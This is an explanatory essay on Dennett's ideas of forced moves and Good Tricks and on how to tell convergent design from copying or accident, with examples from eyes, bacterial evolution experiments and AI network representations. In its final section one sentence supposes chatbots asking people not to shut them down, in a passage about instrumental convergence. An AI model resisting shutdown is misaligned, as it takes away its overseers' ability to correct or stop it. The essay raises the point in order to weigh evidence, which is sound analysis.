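# Dennett's Good Tricks and Forced Moves: When Independent Searches Find the Same Design

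## What Dennett meant by forced moves and Good Tricks

"Forced moves" and "Good Tricks" are designs that recur in separate lineages of living things, or in separate workshops, because they work. The terms come from Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote about minds and evolution. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he argued that natural selection is a mindless step-by-step procedure, and that such a procedure can account for all the design in nature and, through human beings, in culture.

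A forced move is the only acceptable solution to a problem under given circumstances. A Good Trick is a design so useful that searches for a solution are likely to find it, even though alternatives exist. An argument that any competent search would arrive at a particular design usually relies on one of these ideas, and the two support quite different conclusions.

### Design Space and the search through it

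Dennett starts by imagining a library of every possible genome, in which each volume is a long string of the four DNA letters. The number of volumes is finite, but it exceeds any astronomical quantity by so much that Dennett calls it "Vast", with a capital letter. The genomes that have ever existed fill a "Vanishing" part of the library. Dennett argues that books, engines and calculations belong in the same space as genomes, since the people who make them are themselves products of evolution. He calls this space of all possible designs, both living things and human products, Design Space. Dennett never defined it mathematically, and later acknowledged that it was a philosophical idea and not a scientific formulation, so anyone who wants to count the alternatives to a design has to supply the measure.

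Natural selection moves populations through this space. Copying errors produce new genomes close to the existing ones. Most errors that have any effect are harmful, but organisms with the few helpful ones leave more descendants, whose genomes are then copied with new errors. Without selection a lineage only drifts, which Dennett likens to sideways motion (p. 125); selection adds "lifting". Natural selection and engineering are both search processes, meaning procedures that generate designs and keep some of them.

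The search is local, since it starts from an existing lineage and every intermediate step has to be a living thing. Dennett therefore proposes in chapter 5 that we ask how accessible an organism's genome is from a stated starting point, instead of asking only whether the organism is biologically possible. Accessibility comes in degrees, so a ten-pound tomato is presumably more accessible than a flying horse.

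Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar features in different lineages. Eyes are the standard example, and powered flight is another, having evolved four times in two phyla. Such similarities need explaining because two independently chosen points in a space this large will almost never resemble each other, Dennett writes on page 132, "unless there is a reason". Chapter 6 is largely about what sort of reason that might be.

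### Forced moves, deep and shallow

Dennett asks what we could predict about life on another planet. It would almost certainly have a metabolism, though we can't predict what it would eat. Complex molecules break down over time, as the second law of thermodynamics requires, so anything that cannot take in fresh material and repair itself will not last long.

On page 128 Dennett compares this to chess, where a player sometimes has only one move that avoids disaster. Chess players call it a forced move. The rules of chess and the laws of physics allow the player to do something else, but a player who wants to stay in the game has no alternative. Metabolism is a forced move for anything that needs to stay alive, and so is some kind of boundary between the organism and the rest of the world, because without one there is nothing definite to preserve.

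The case for eyes is weaker, since life doesn't require vision and plants do well without it. But suppose an organism lives by moving about in a transparent or nearly transparent medium with plenty of light. Moving works much better with information about distant objects, and vision supplies that information accurately and efficiently. Under those conditions, Dennett concludes, vision is "a very good bet". The argument depends on each condition, so it fails without light or movement.

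Both arguments have the form "if you want goal G, then in these circumstances you must do this", which Dennett traces to Kant's hypothetical imperative on page 129. Natural selection has no goals, but survival and reproduction fill that role because lineages that fail at them die out. The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, also has this form. An argument of this kind can fail because it is wrong about the goal or the circumstances, or because there is another way to achieve the goal.

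The circumstances that force a move deserve the most suspicion, because Dennett allows two kinds of reason why only one way is open. Deep reasons come from physics, mathematics or logic, and hold everywhere. Shallow reasons are historical. The lineage once had several ways to solve the problem, but an accident committed it to one, and the others are now out of reach. Dennett calls the result a "virtual necessity".

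His model for the shallow kind is the typewriter keyboard. The computer scientist Seymour Papert, whom Dennett quotes on pages 122 and 123, used the top row of letters as an emblem of technology that has got stuck. Early typewriters jammed, and the QWERTY layout reduced jamming by separating keys that typists often struck one after another. Better machines removed the problem, but by then so many people had learned the layout that changing it was too difficult. A QWERTY phenomenon is a feature that persists because of an early historical choice, not because it is now the best option.

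The same feature can therefore be both a forced move and a QWERTY phenomenon, depending on the circumstances considered. A typewriter company in 1950 had practically no choice of layout if it wanted to sell machines, while an engineer on another planet would have no reason to arrive at that layout. As Dennett puts it on page 129, "The more universal the circumstances, the more universal the necessity." Anyone who calls a design forced should therefore say which circumstances they are holding fixed.

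### Numbers, numerals and base ten

In his next examples, Dennett supposes that we have made contact with intelligent aliens and found that they do some things our way. We would not be surprised if they used our arithmetic, "because arithmetic is right", but we would be astonished if they wrote it with our numerals, which are arbitrary names for numbers. Any mark could name the number after four (Dennett suggests "§"), and people on Earth use several sets of numerals. If the aliens wrote 1, 2 and 3 as we do, we would conclude that one side had somehow got them from the other.

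Dennett's rule of thumb (p. 132) is that when no option is much better than the rest, our surprise at a match should be proportional to how many ways of doing the thing we think there are. His examples fall on this single scale roughly as follows.

| Feature | Alternatives | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | None that lasts | Forced move, for a deep reason |
| Arithmetic | None that works | Forced move, for a deep reason |
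| Eyes, in animals that move in the light | Some, mostly worse | Good Trick |
| Binary code in computers | Some, less convenient | Good Trick |
| Five digits on a hand | Several, apparently as good | QWERTY phenomenon, probably |
| The shapes of the numerals | Vast | Arbitrary, and kept by history |

Base ten is the most instructive example because it does not fit in any one row. We count in tens because we have ten fingers. Counting on whatever is available is a fairly obvious solution, though Dennett does not call it forced. Having two hands also makes sense, since bodies have good reasons to be symmetrical and many tasks require holding one thing while working on another. But having five fingers on each hand looks like an accident that became fixed hundreds of millions of years ago. The Maya, with the same hands, counted in twenties. Base ten therefore results from several sensible steps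 and one apparent accident, and an alien with six fingers on each hand might arrive at base twelve by equally sensible steps.

Dennett then partly retracts this, suggesting that five may have an advantage nobody has worked out, in which case aliens who counted in tens would be no great coincidence. This points to a weakness in the scale, which measures only the alternatives we can think of. We may think a design is forced because nobody has imagined a rival, or accidental because nobody has understood its advantages.

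### Minsky's Sparseness Principle

That worry also applies to arithmetic, since there might be other, equally good systems that a different kind of mind would find first. Dennett argues that there are not, relying on the Sparseness Principle proposed by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. According to this principle, if the results of two fairly simple processes resemble each other, they will usually turn out to be exactly the same. Minsky (1985) supports it with an experiment and a childhood memory in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*.

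In the experiment, Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, tried to look at all possible computers, starting with the simplest. They wrote out one Turing machine after another, each a minimal abstract computer consisting of a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that a machine with a similar but different way of counting would have to be far more complicated, so a mind that began its search with the simplest machines would find ordinary counting many times before it found an alternative.

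As a schoolboy, Minsky had also tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus. He spent days making up multiplication tables, but got either wrong arithmetic, in which one and two came out equal, or a system with no signs at all. The essay invites the reader to try something similar by leaving out the number 4. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so must 7 and 9. The repairs go on until the numbers have their old properties under new names.

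Minsky attributes this stiffness to the scarcity of short sets of rules. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits and over a million strings of twenty, so rules ten digits long can generate at most about one in a thousand of the twenty-digit results. If a result changes slightly, usually no short set of rules will generate the new version. Simple systems are therefore isolated, with no similar systems that are equally simple.

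The evidence is weak for so broad a conclusion. Lengthening a string by one is a very small part of arithmetic, and which machines count as simple depends on the notation used to list them. Minsky called the arguments "very weak" at the outset and granted that sparseness must fail somewhere, since complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. Dennett repeats the principle without those reservations and extends it to necessary truths in general. The case for arithmetic is strong anyway, because anyone can check that altering it breaks it. The principle adds a different explanation of convergence. Eyes recur because they are useful, but on Minsky's account any search that began with simple processes would find counting early, whether or not it was useful, because it is so easy to reach.

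### Newton and the works nobody else would have made

Since Design Space includes human products, the same distinctions ought to hold for inventions and ideas. Dennett extends them on pages 139 and 140 with a puzzle from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in which one of four masterpieces has to vanish: Newton's *Principia*, Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, Mozart's *Don Giovanni* or the Eiffel Tower. Humphrey would give up the *Principia* without much hesitation, because it was the only replaceable one. If Newton had not written it, someone else would have, probably within a few years.

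In Dennett's terms, Newton's work reached a favoured location that many paths lead to, while the excellence of a poem or an opera depends much more on its particular history. Dennett applies the point to copyright on page 141. Nobody can own the result of a multiplication, because it is a forced move and anyone who did the calculation would get the same answer.

Humphrey's claim about the *Principia* is a reasonable guess about a history that did not happen. The calculus gives it some support, since Newton and Leibniz both developed it and quarrelled over who was first. But they had read much of the same mathematics, and two searches that start from nearly the same place are weaker evidence than two that start far apart. They also wrote the calculus differently, Newton with dots and Leibniz with the letter d, so the distinction between numbers and numerals applies here too. Someone else would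 have supplied the laws of motion and gravitation, but hardly the same book with the same proofs. Dennett makes the related qualification that scientists would be appalled to lose Newton's actual work and keep only the results, because its methods can be used again elsewhere.

### Where "Good Trick" comes from

Dennett uses the phrase "Good Trick" on page 77 of the book, in a passage revised from *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In that earlier book, he used it for a behavioural talent that protects an animal or greatly improves its chances, as part of an account of how learning can speed up evolution. The phrase does not appear in the later pages on forced moves, where he writes of good bets and, once, of a "Good Idea".

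Dennett adapted an example from a computer simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan to show how learning can help a population evolve a Good Trick. An animal's brain has ten connections, each of which can take one of two forms, so there are 1,024 possible wirings. One wiring gives the Good Trick and all the others are about equally useless. Natural selection alone has almost no chance of establishing the trick, because a wiring that is nine-tenths right brings no benefit, and the rare animal born with the right one will probably not pass it on intact. But suppose the animals can rewire themselves by trial and error during their lives, and keep the trick if they find it. An animal born one change away will tend to find it soon, while one born ten changes away will probably never find it. Animals born close to the right wiring therefore leave more offspring, and over many generations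 the population moves closer until its members are born with the trick or very nearly so, even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes. Biologists call this process the Baldwin Effect.

In this first use, a Good Trick was valuable and very hard to find. By page 307, where Dennett writes of lineages that "grope towards the Good Tricks in Design Space", the phrase has come to mean designs that evolution can be relied on to find. A Good Trick in this later sense must be within reach of the search as well as valuable, and value alone doesn't put a design within reach. In the wiring example, selection could climb to the isolated peak only because learning turned it into a slope.

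Prescott (2007) took up Dennett's terms in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, a survey of the evolution of nervous systems for designs that might transfer to robots. Prescott credited jellyfish and their relatives with some good tricks for controlling behaviour largely without specialised machinery for choosing between actions. Dennett also used the terms in later books. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett emphasises "competence without comprehension", the ability of a natural system to do something sophisticated without understanding why it works. A lineage that has come upon a Good Trick has this kind of competence. Pievani and Sanguettoli (2020), in *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett’s Criticism*, argue that by then Dennett had also accepted a few insights of Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist whose emphasis on accident in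 evolution Dennett had attacked in the 1995 book.

### How strong the claim is

Dennett makes his strongest statement on page 308, where he writes that if the history of life were replayed a thousand times, the Good Tricks would turn up again and again, "by one lineage or another". Those last words limit the claim a good deal. If a hundred lineages face the same problem and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain design, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. The design is then almost certain to appear somewhere, even though any given lineage has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

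The lineage must also have the problem that the trick solves. Dennett remarks on page 134 that creatures without eyes are no worse designed than the rest of us, since their ancestors never had that problem to solve. The lineage must also be able to reach the design, and Dennett allows on page 128 that eyes may not be "available" to a lineage for QWERTY reasons. He borrows the example of horned birds, which don't exist, from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Nobody knows whether horns would be useless to a bird or whether there is no way to get from a bird's genome to a horned one. Maynard Smith is similarly cautious about what a second run of evolution would produce, in a forecast that Dennett quotes with approval on page 306. He expects that many animals would evolve eyes and that some would probably fly, but he is less certain about flight because animals might never come out onto the land.

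These limits apply to forced moves too. A chess player can overlook the only saving move and lose, and a lineage that misses a forced move dies out. Every surviving lineage should therefore have the design, just as everything alive has a metabolism, but we can learn little from the survivors about how many searches failed to find it.

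## How to test whether a design was rediscovered, copied or reached by accident

The same design can turn up in two places without being a Good Trick. One lineage or workshop may have copied it from the other, both may have found it because it was easy to reach, or we may be seeing a few lucky successes and overlooking many failures. Four checks help tell these cases apart: stating the problem the design solves, looking for signs of copying, asking how easily the search could reach the design, and counting the searches that missed it. The order matters because we can't count the failures until we know which lineages faced the problem.

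### State the problem and the circumstances

Woodpeckers and aye-ayes both dig grubs out of dead wood to eat. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grub out with a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur, chisels with its teeth and uses a long, flexible finger. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) treats the pair as a failure to converge, since they do the same job with different anatomy. But if the design is described as "a tool for getting grubs out of wood", it did evolve twice. Anyone can rescue a claim of convergence by describing the design more broadly, so it is best to settle the description before looking for examples.

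The kiwi can be accurately described in two ways that support opposite conclusions about convergence. Dennett counts it as evidence of convergence (p. 306) because this flightless bird evolved in New Zealand without mammals to compete with and came to resemble them in many ways. The review by Blount and colleagues lists kiwis among animals whose way of life evolved only once.

The circumstances in which a design evolved need the same care. Many groups of plants have separately evolved C4 or CAM, two forms of photosynthesis that lose less water than the ordinary kind. Nearly all of these plants now live in dry places, which is good evidence that saving water is the problem being solved. It also means that we can infer from the repeated origins what tends to happen to plants in dry places, but very little about plants in a rainforest.

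### Check for copying

Dennett's rule for recognising copies is that shared quirks are much better evidence than shared excellence (p. 136). Shared excellence is poor evidence because two independent searches may both arrive at an excellent design, but nothing about the problem would lead both to the same quirk. Biologists call a similarity inherited from a common ancestor a homology. Dennett's example, from the biologist Mark Ridley, is the small bones in the mammalian ear, which correspond to bones in the jaws of reptiles. An ear does not have to use those particular bones, but mammals inherited them from ancestors that used them in the jaw.

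The rule works for documents too. In 1988 the historian of astronomy Otto Neugebauer received a photograph of a scrap of Greek papyrus with a column of numbers on it. He worked out that it was part of a Babylonian table of the moon's position. Dennett explains on page 139 that another astronomer working independently would have got numbers close to these, but not exactly the same ones. Publishers of reference books use the same principle when they plant a few invented entries, which a rival could only have got by copying.

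The more equally good designs there are, the more strongly a match suggests copying. Suppose that k designs are equally good and that a search is equally likely to end at any of them. Two independent searches will then match with probability 1/k, whereas faithful copying always produces a match, so a match favours copying by k to 1. If the design is a forced move, k is 1 and the match favours neither explanation.

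These figures are only an illustration, since we rarely know k. We also have to combine the ratio with how likely copying was in the first place. If the odds were 100 to 1 against any contact between the two sources, a match among 1,000 options would shift them to 10 to 1 in favour.

Copying can also happen between lineages. Bacteria pass genes to one another on plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the main chromosome. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* normally can't live on citrate when oxygen is present, but biologists have occasionally found wild strains that can. According to the review by Blount and colleagues, those strains had picked up foreign plasmids, so they shouldn't be counted as separate discoveries.

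### Eyes and the Pax6 gene

Eyes are harder to classify. The usual estimate, published by Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr in 1977, is that light-sensing organs arose independently at least 40 times and perhaps 65 times or more. Natasha Picciani and colleagues (2018) counted at least eight origins of eyes among jellyfish and their relatives alone. Their quirks often point to independent origins. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes like cameras, with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. But in vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot, while in octopuses they leave from behind and cause none.

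The genes complicate this picture. Animals as different as flies and mice have versions of a gene called Pax6, which helps start eye development. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly's version in parts of the larva where it is normally inactive, and the adult flies had extra eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. The mouse version, when put into flies, also produced extra fly eyes. Flies and mice must have inherited this gene from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago.

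Gehring concluded that all animal eyes descend from a single simple prototype. Many biologists conclude only that the ancestor passed on a control gene and light-sensitive proteins, which its descendants separately used to evolve eyes with lenses. On either view, forty origins of the eye are weaker evidence than forty independent searches would be, because the searches started with some of the same parts. So it makes sense to check each part separately for copying. The lens of an octopus eye can have an independent origin, meaning that it was not copied from an earlier lens, even if the gene that starts the eye's development was copied.

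A comparison between more distantly related organisms would be stronger evidence of rediscovery. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points to the warnowiids, single-celled plankton with something like a camera eye. They are not animals, so their eye cannot be a modified animal eye.

### Check how reachable the design was

A design that arose independently may still owe its success as much to the search method as to its value. The simulation behind Dennett's wiring example shows that a design's reachability, which he discussed as accessibility from a starting point, can vary greatly while its value stays the same.

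Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, gave each simulated organism 20 genes. Each gene made one possible connection in a small neural network present, absent or open to learning. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible networks brought any benefit.

Mills and Watson describe the setup in *Genetic Assimilation and Canalisation in The Baldwin Effect*. The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, on average, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open to learning. During its life, each organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections, stopping if it found the good network. The sooner it found the network, the more offspring it was likely to have.

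An organism with ten genes set correctly and ten left open has to find one setting out of 2^10, or 1,024. Its chance of doing so in 1,000 tries is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62 per cent. With 15 genes open the chance is about 3 per cent, and with five open success is practically certain. An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. The starting population has a few organisms with no wrong genes, about three in 1,000, since the chance of having none is 0.75^20.

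Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem without learning. When Mills and Watson repeated the comparison, populations without learning took an average of more than 3,000 generations to find the good network, while those with learning needed very few. The good network was equally valuable in both cases. Anyone who claims that "any competent search" would find a design therefore has to specify the kind of search and its starting point.

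Many readers took more from the original 1987 experiment than it showed. Fontanari and Santos (2017) point out in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that selection favoured the ability to learn the good network, but the runs did not show the population coming to be born with it, which the Baldwin Effect requires. Once a few tries are enough to learn the last connections, having them fixed at birth gives hardly any advantage.

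Fontanari and Santos ran the model until every organism had the same genes. Without learning, they estimated the chance of the fully inborn network taking over at roughly one in ten million. With learning, it took over in about 17 per cent of runs. They doubt that many structures in nature are useless until complete, so the model is better evidence about how search can work than about how any particular organ evolved.

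### Designs that recur because they are easy to produce

A design can also be common because evolution reaches it easily, even when it has no advantage over its rivals. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles, as a simplified model of how proteins join together. Selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes had equal fitness. The 17 most symmetrical ones make up just over a millionth of the total, yet they accounted for about 30 per cent of the outcomes.

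Random sets of genes are more likely to produce symmetrical shapes because genes work somewhat like a computer program. Someone typing at random is very unlikely to type 1,000 alternating zeros and ones, but much more likely to type a short program that prints "01" 500 times. A symmetrical shape likewise needs fewer instructions because it repeats its parts. Johnston and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability P of a form, P ≤ 2^(−aK − b), where K is the estimated length of the form's shortest description and a and b are constants for the system. Each additional unit of K lowers the limit by the same factor.

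Symmetrical arrangements are far more common among known protein complexes than among all the possible ones, and natural RNA shapes occur about as often as random sampling of sequences would predict. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in "biomorphs", the branching figures Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate how bodies evolve, but notes that it will be harder to demonstrate in the development of real animals.

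This result also affects the calculation about copying, because the chance that two independent searches match is the sum of the squares of the designs' probabilities, which equals 1/k only when all the designs are equally likely. For the 16-tile shapes, 1/k is about one in 13 million, but the 17 symmetrical shapes alone raise the chance of a match to at least 0.3²/17, or about one in 190. Someone who assumed that equally good shapes were equally likely would overstate the evidence for copying by a factor of nearly 70,000.

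A simple design found again and again may be a Good Trick or merely easy to reach by chance. One test is to generate designs at random, without selecting for usefulness, and see how often this one appears.

### Count the failures as well as the repeats

Lists of convergent designs contain only the successes. Gould, the palaeontologist whom Dennett attacked, argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life looks much less predictable once we consider what might have happened instead. His evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a quarry in British Columbia with fossils of strange animals about half a billion years old, most of which left no descendants. He saw no reason to think the survivors were better designed than the rest, and suspected that survival was largely a matter of luck. He thought that if we could rewind the "tape of life" and play it again, nothing like human beings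 would be likely to appear.

The philosopher John Beatty later pointed out that Gould's argument is ambiguous. In some passages Gould imagines restarting from exactly the same conditions, which would test whether later chance events alter the outcome. In others he imagines changing some small detail first, which would test how sensitive the outcome is to the starting point.

Dennett replies on pages 299 to 309 that Gould's inability to see why some animals survived is no evidence that there was no reason, particularly when we have only the fossil outlines of their organs. He also asks what Gould means by "we". If Gould means himself and Dennett, nobody needs a theory of mass extinction to know that they would not be born again, and if he means air-breathing land vertebrates in general, they might well reappear. The interesting case in between is creatures with language and technology, and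 Dennett finds no evidence about them in Gould's book. His main argument is that convergent evolution is itself a replay of the tape. Whichever lineages survive will tend towards the same Good Tricks, so it may not matter much which ones they are.

The first two points are fair. The third works for eyes, which have appeared many times. But it can't settle the case Gould cared about most, because language and technology on the human scale have appeared only once. Some features could have arisen by accident even if others evolved convergently.

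Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould had celebrated, takes the opposite view to Gould. He argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices" and that something very like a human being was inevitable. One of his examples is flight, which evolved at least twice, and conceivably four times, among the dinosaurs related to birds. He also argues that major steps such as the nervous system were likely because many of the necessary molecules already existed in simpler organisms.

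That last argument supports his case less than it seems to. The lineages that took the next step had inherited the same parts, just as the flying dinosaurs had feathers and walked on two legs before they flew. Having those parts probably made the step easier, so these successes tell us little about a lineage that started without them.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Biologists have now performed, on a small scale, the replay experiment that Gould believed nobody could ever perform. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, so we know exactly how many searches there were, which is unusual. He gave them all the same food, a small amount of glucose. Each day his team transfers a hundredth of every population to fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

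After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor. Many have mutations in the same genes, though seldom the same mutation. A major exception to this pattern is the ability to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen. The liquid contains plenty of citrate, so this ability opens up a large new food supply, but only one population evolved it, after about 31,000 generations.

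Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the change to a duplicated stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it is off when oxygen is present. The duplication placed a copy next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

This might have happened only once because the duplication is very rare, in which case it could have come at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out which, the researchers revived 270 samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. The replays produced 17 citrate-eating mutants from 13 of the samples, and all 13 dated from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made citrate-eating easier to evolve.

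Conway Morris accepts that accident was decisive here but considers it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability on plasmids. That is a fair point about microbes in general, but it does not explain why 11 populations with the same ancestor and the same food did not evolve such a valuable design.

A different experiment explains this better. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew the bacteria with citrate as their only food, or with a little other food that soon ran out. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, and the first necessary changes appeared in as few as 12 generations. Some mutants came from the strain that Lenski's experiment started with. The only strain that never evolved this ability lacked the citrate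 transport gene.

The timing of the transfers probably accounts for much of the difference. Blount and colleagues found that bacteria with only the first version of the trait took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. Lenski transferred his cultures daily, so these bacteria had no time to benefit, whereas Van Hofwegen and colleagues left theirs for a week or longer. With the same species and the same food, the design was therefore a rare accident under daily transfers but a fairly reliable result when the cultures were left longer.

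Even a clean count leaves a lot of uncertainty. With one success in 12 populations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success per population runs from about 0.2 to 38 per cent.

In a 2018 review of 51 laboratory studies, Blount and colleagues found that replicate populations usually improve by similar amounts, but differ more in their traits and more still in their genes. In one study, bacteria from Lenski's 12 populations at first differed widely in how well they grew on a new sugar, maltose, but were nearly equal after 1,000 generations on it. In other experiments, earlier history left lasting differences.

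Repetition and dependence on history can occur together, as *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found in starving bacteria. The same mutation may appear in many populations but help only those that already have another mutation. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, report a case in which a population's history limited how far it could diversify.

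### One-off designs and missing counts

Outside the laboratory, we seldom know how many lineages faced a problem and failed to find the design. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, three of them within the order that includes cats and dogs. We can't say how reliable a solution they were, because nobody knows how many other predators hunted similar prey in similar conditions without evolving them. Other animals appear to be one-offs, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus. Losos, who co-wrote the review, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that there is little use in collecting more examples of either kind, and that the question now is why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

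Some innovations that seem to have evolved only once may have evolved repeatedly. In *Historical Contingency and the Purported Uniqueness of Evolutionary Innovations*, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij (2006) compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that arose repeatedly, and found that the supposedly unique ones were significantly older. Early evolution may have been less repeatable, but Vermeij preferred the explanation that other lineages made the same innovations long ago and then died out without leaving a trace we can recognise. If so, we overcount the ancient designs that evolved only once, whereas the usual lists of repeated evolution leave such cases out.

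In both the experiments and the natural cases, close relatives converge more often than distant ones, and more often through the same genes, though there are exceptions. Close relatives start near each other in Design Space and have inherited many of the same parts. If a design evolved independently ten times among closely related species, that may therefore be weaker evidence that any search would find it than if it had evolved twice, in lineages that separated a billion years ago.

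## How to judge whether AI systems share a feature because it is useful

Hunters in every known culture throw their spears pointed end first. Dennett uses this example on page 486 to warn against reading too much into a universal habit, since this one obviously doesn't show that people have a gene for throwing spears that way. Most hunters can work it out for themselves, and the rest will copy their friends. Dennett was criticising biologists such as E. O. Wilson, who took the defence of territory in all cultures as proof of an inherited tendency. Dennett thought people might well have one, but defending territory makes so much sense that they would probably do it without one.

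In a footnote on page 487, Dennett suggests imagining a roomful of "roughly rational robots", which are smart but have no ancestors, and asking whether they would soon settle into a behaviour. If they would, we don't need our ancestry to explain why people do it. For complicated cases, he recommends a computer simulation to aid the imagination.

Language models have no genes, but they learn by predicting huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, so they can pick up almost any common human habit by copying. Developers also train their models on many of the same web pages, use similar network designs, and sometimes train a new model on text that an older one produced. If chatbots from five companies all ask us not to shut them down, they may have found a useful subgoal, or they may be repeating what people write about robots.

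Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) similarly note in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* that many animals have hooves because a common ancestor had them, so the number of hoofed species shows only that hooves are not harmful.

### Designs that engineers keep arriving at

In a survey of nervous systems, Prescott proposes some forced moves as well as good tricks. An animal has to choose between actions it can't perform together, such as feeding and fleeing. Prescott suggests that the first animals with a left and a right side may have needed a central cluster of nerve cells to settle conflicts between the control systems around the body. Later, as vertebrate brains grew, the resources needed for connections may have forced the evolution of central structures such as the basal ganglia.

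A central selector may be useful because it reduces the number of connections a brain needs. If each of n systems needs a direct line to every other system to suppress it, the brain needs n(n − 1) lines. A central selector needs only about 2n, one in and one out for each system. With 100 systems, that is 200 lines instead of 9,900. This argument doesn't depend on counting separate origins, but it does assume that connections take up a lot of resources. They take up far fewer in a robot whose programs all share the same memory, so a central selector may be optional for a robot even if it is a forced move for a vertebrate.

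*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of network design that different research groups invented three to five times. They include attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Under a stricter rule that counted only inventions from different application areas with no authors in common, attention and gating still had four origins each.

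Researchers read each other's papers, so a feature shared by several AI systems may not have been invented independently in each. Someone working on video can borrow an idea from a paper on translation, much as bacteria pick up plasmids from other strains. Spiro acknowledges this and treats his counts as upper bounds. He also lists only features with at least three inventions, so we can't tell from his list how many groups faced the same problem and solved it differently.

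Spiro's other data bear more directly on usefulness. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a network and measure the effect on performance. Spiro collected 568 experiments that removed a whole component. Performance fell in 68 per cent of them, hardly changed in 19 per cent and improved in 13 per cent. A component's presence in a published design is therefore fair but not conclusive evidence that it helps. Even when removing a component lowers performance, the reason may be only that engineers built the rest of the network around it, just as a typist trained on QWERTY would slow down on a better keyboard.

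### Representations of images and text

AI systems share some features that nobody designed. A trained network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input, and we can measure how close any two of these lists are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learned from different kinds of data. In one test, they took pictures with captions and compared each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap grew as the language models improved.

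In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs. Even for two unrelated networks, the CKA score rises roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the representations and n is the number of examples, so larger networks score higher by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 30-layer networks give 900 chances of a lucky match, and deeper networks give more.

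To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that captions no longer matched pictures, repeated the calculation, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which examples they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

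Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that this correction can itself remove a trend. For LLaMA-1, a family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider the wider kind of convergence an open question.

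They also questioned a test that seemed to support it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) had found that networks agree on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the examples. But about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly measured neighbour overlap again.

The agreement about neighbours is fairly well supported, but it may not have arisen independently. Some of the vision models tested, such as CLIP, learned from pictures with captions, so their training data already included human descriptions. Models such as DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, are better evidence, although people still chose what to photograph. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that networks could share a statistical model of their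 data without this showing that there is a single reality behind the data.

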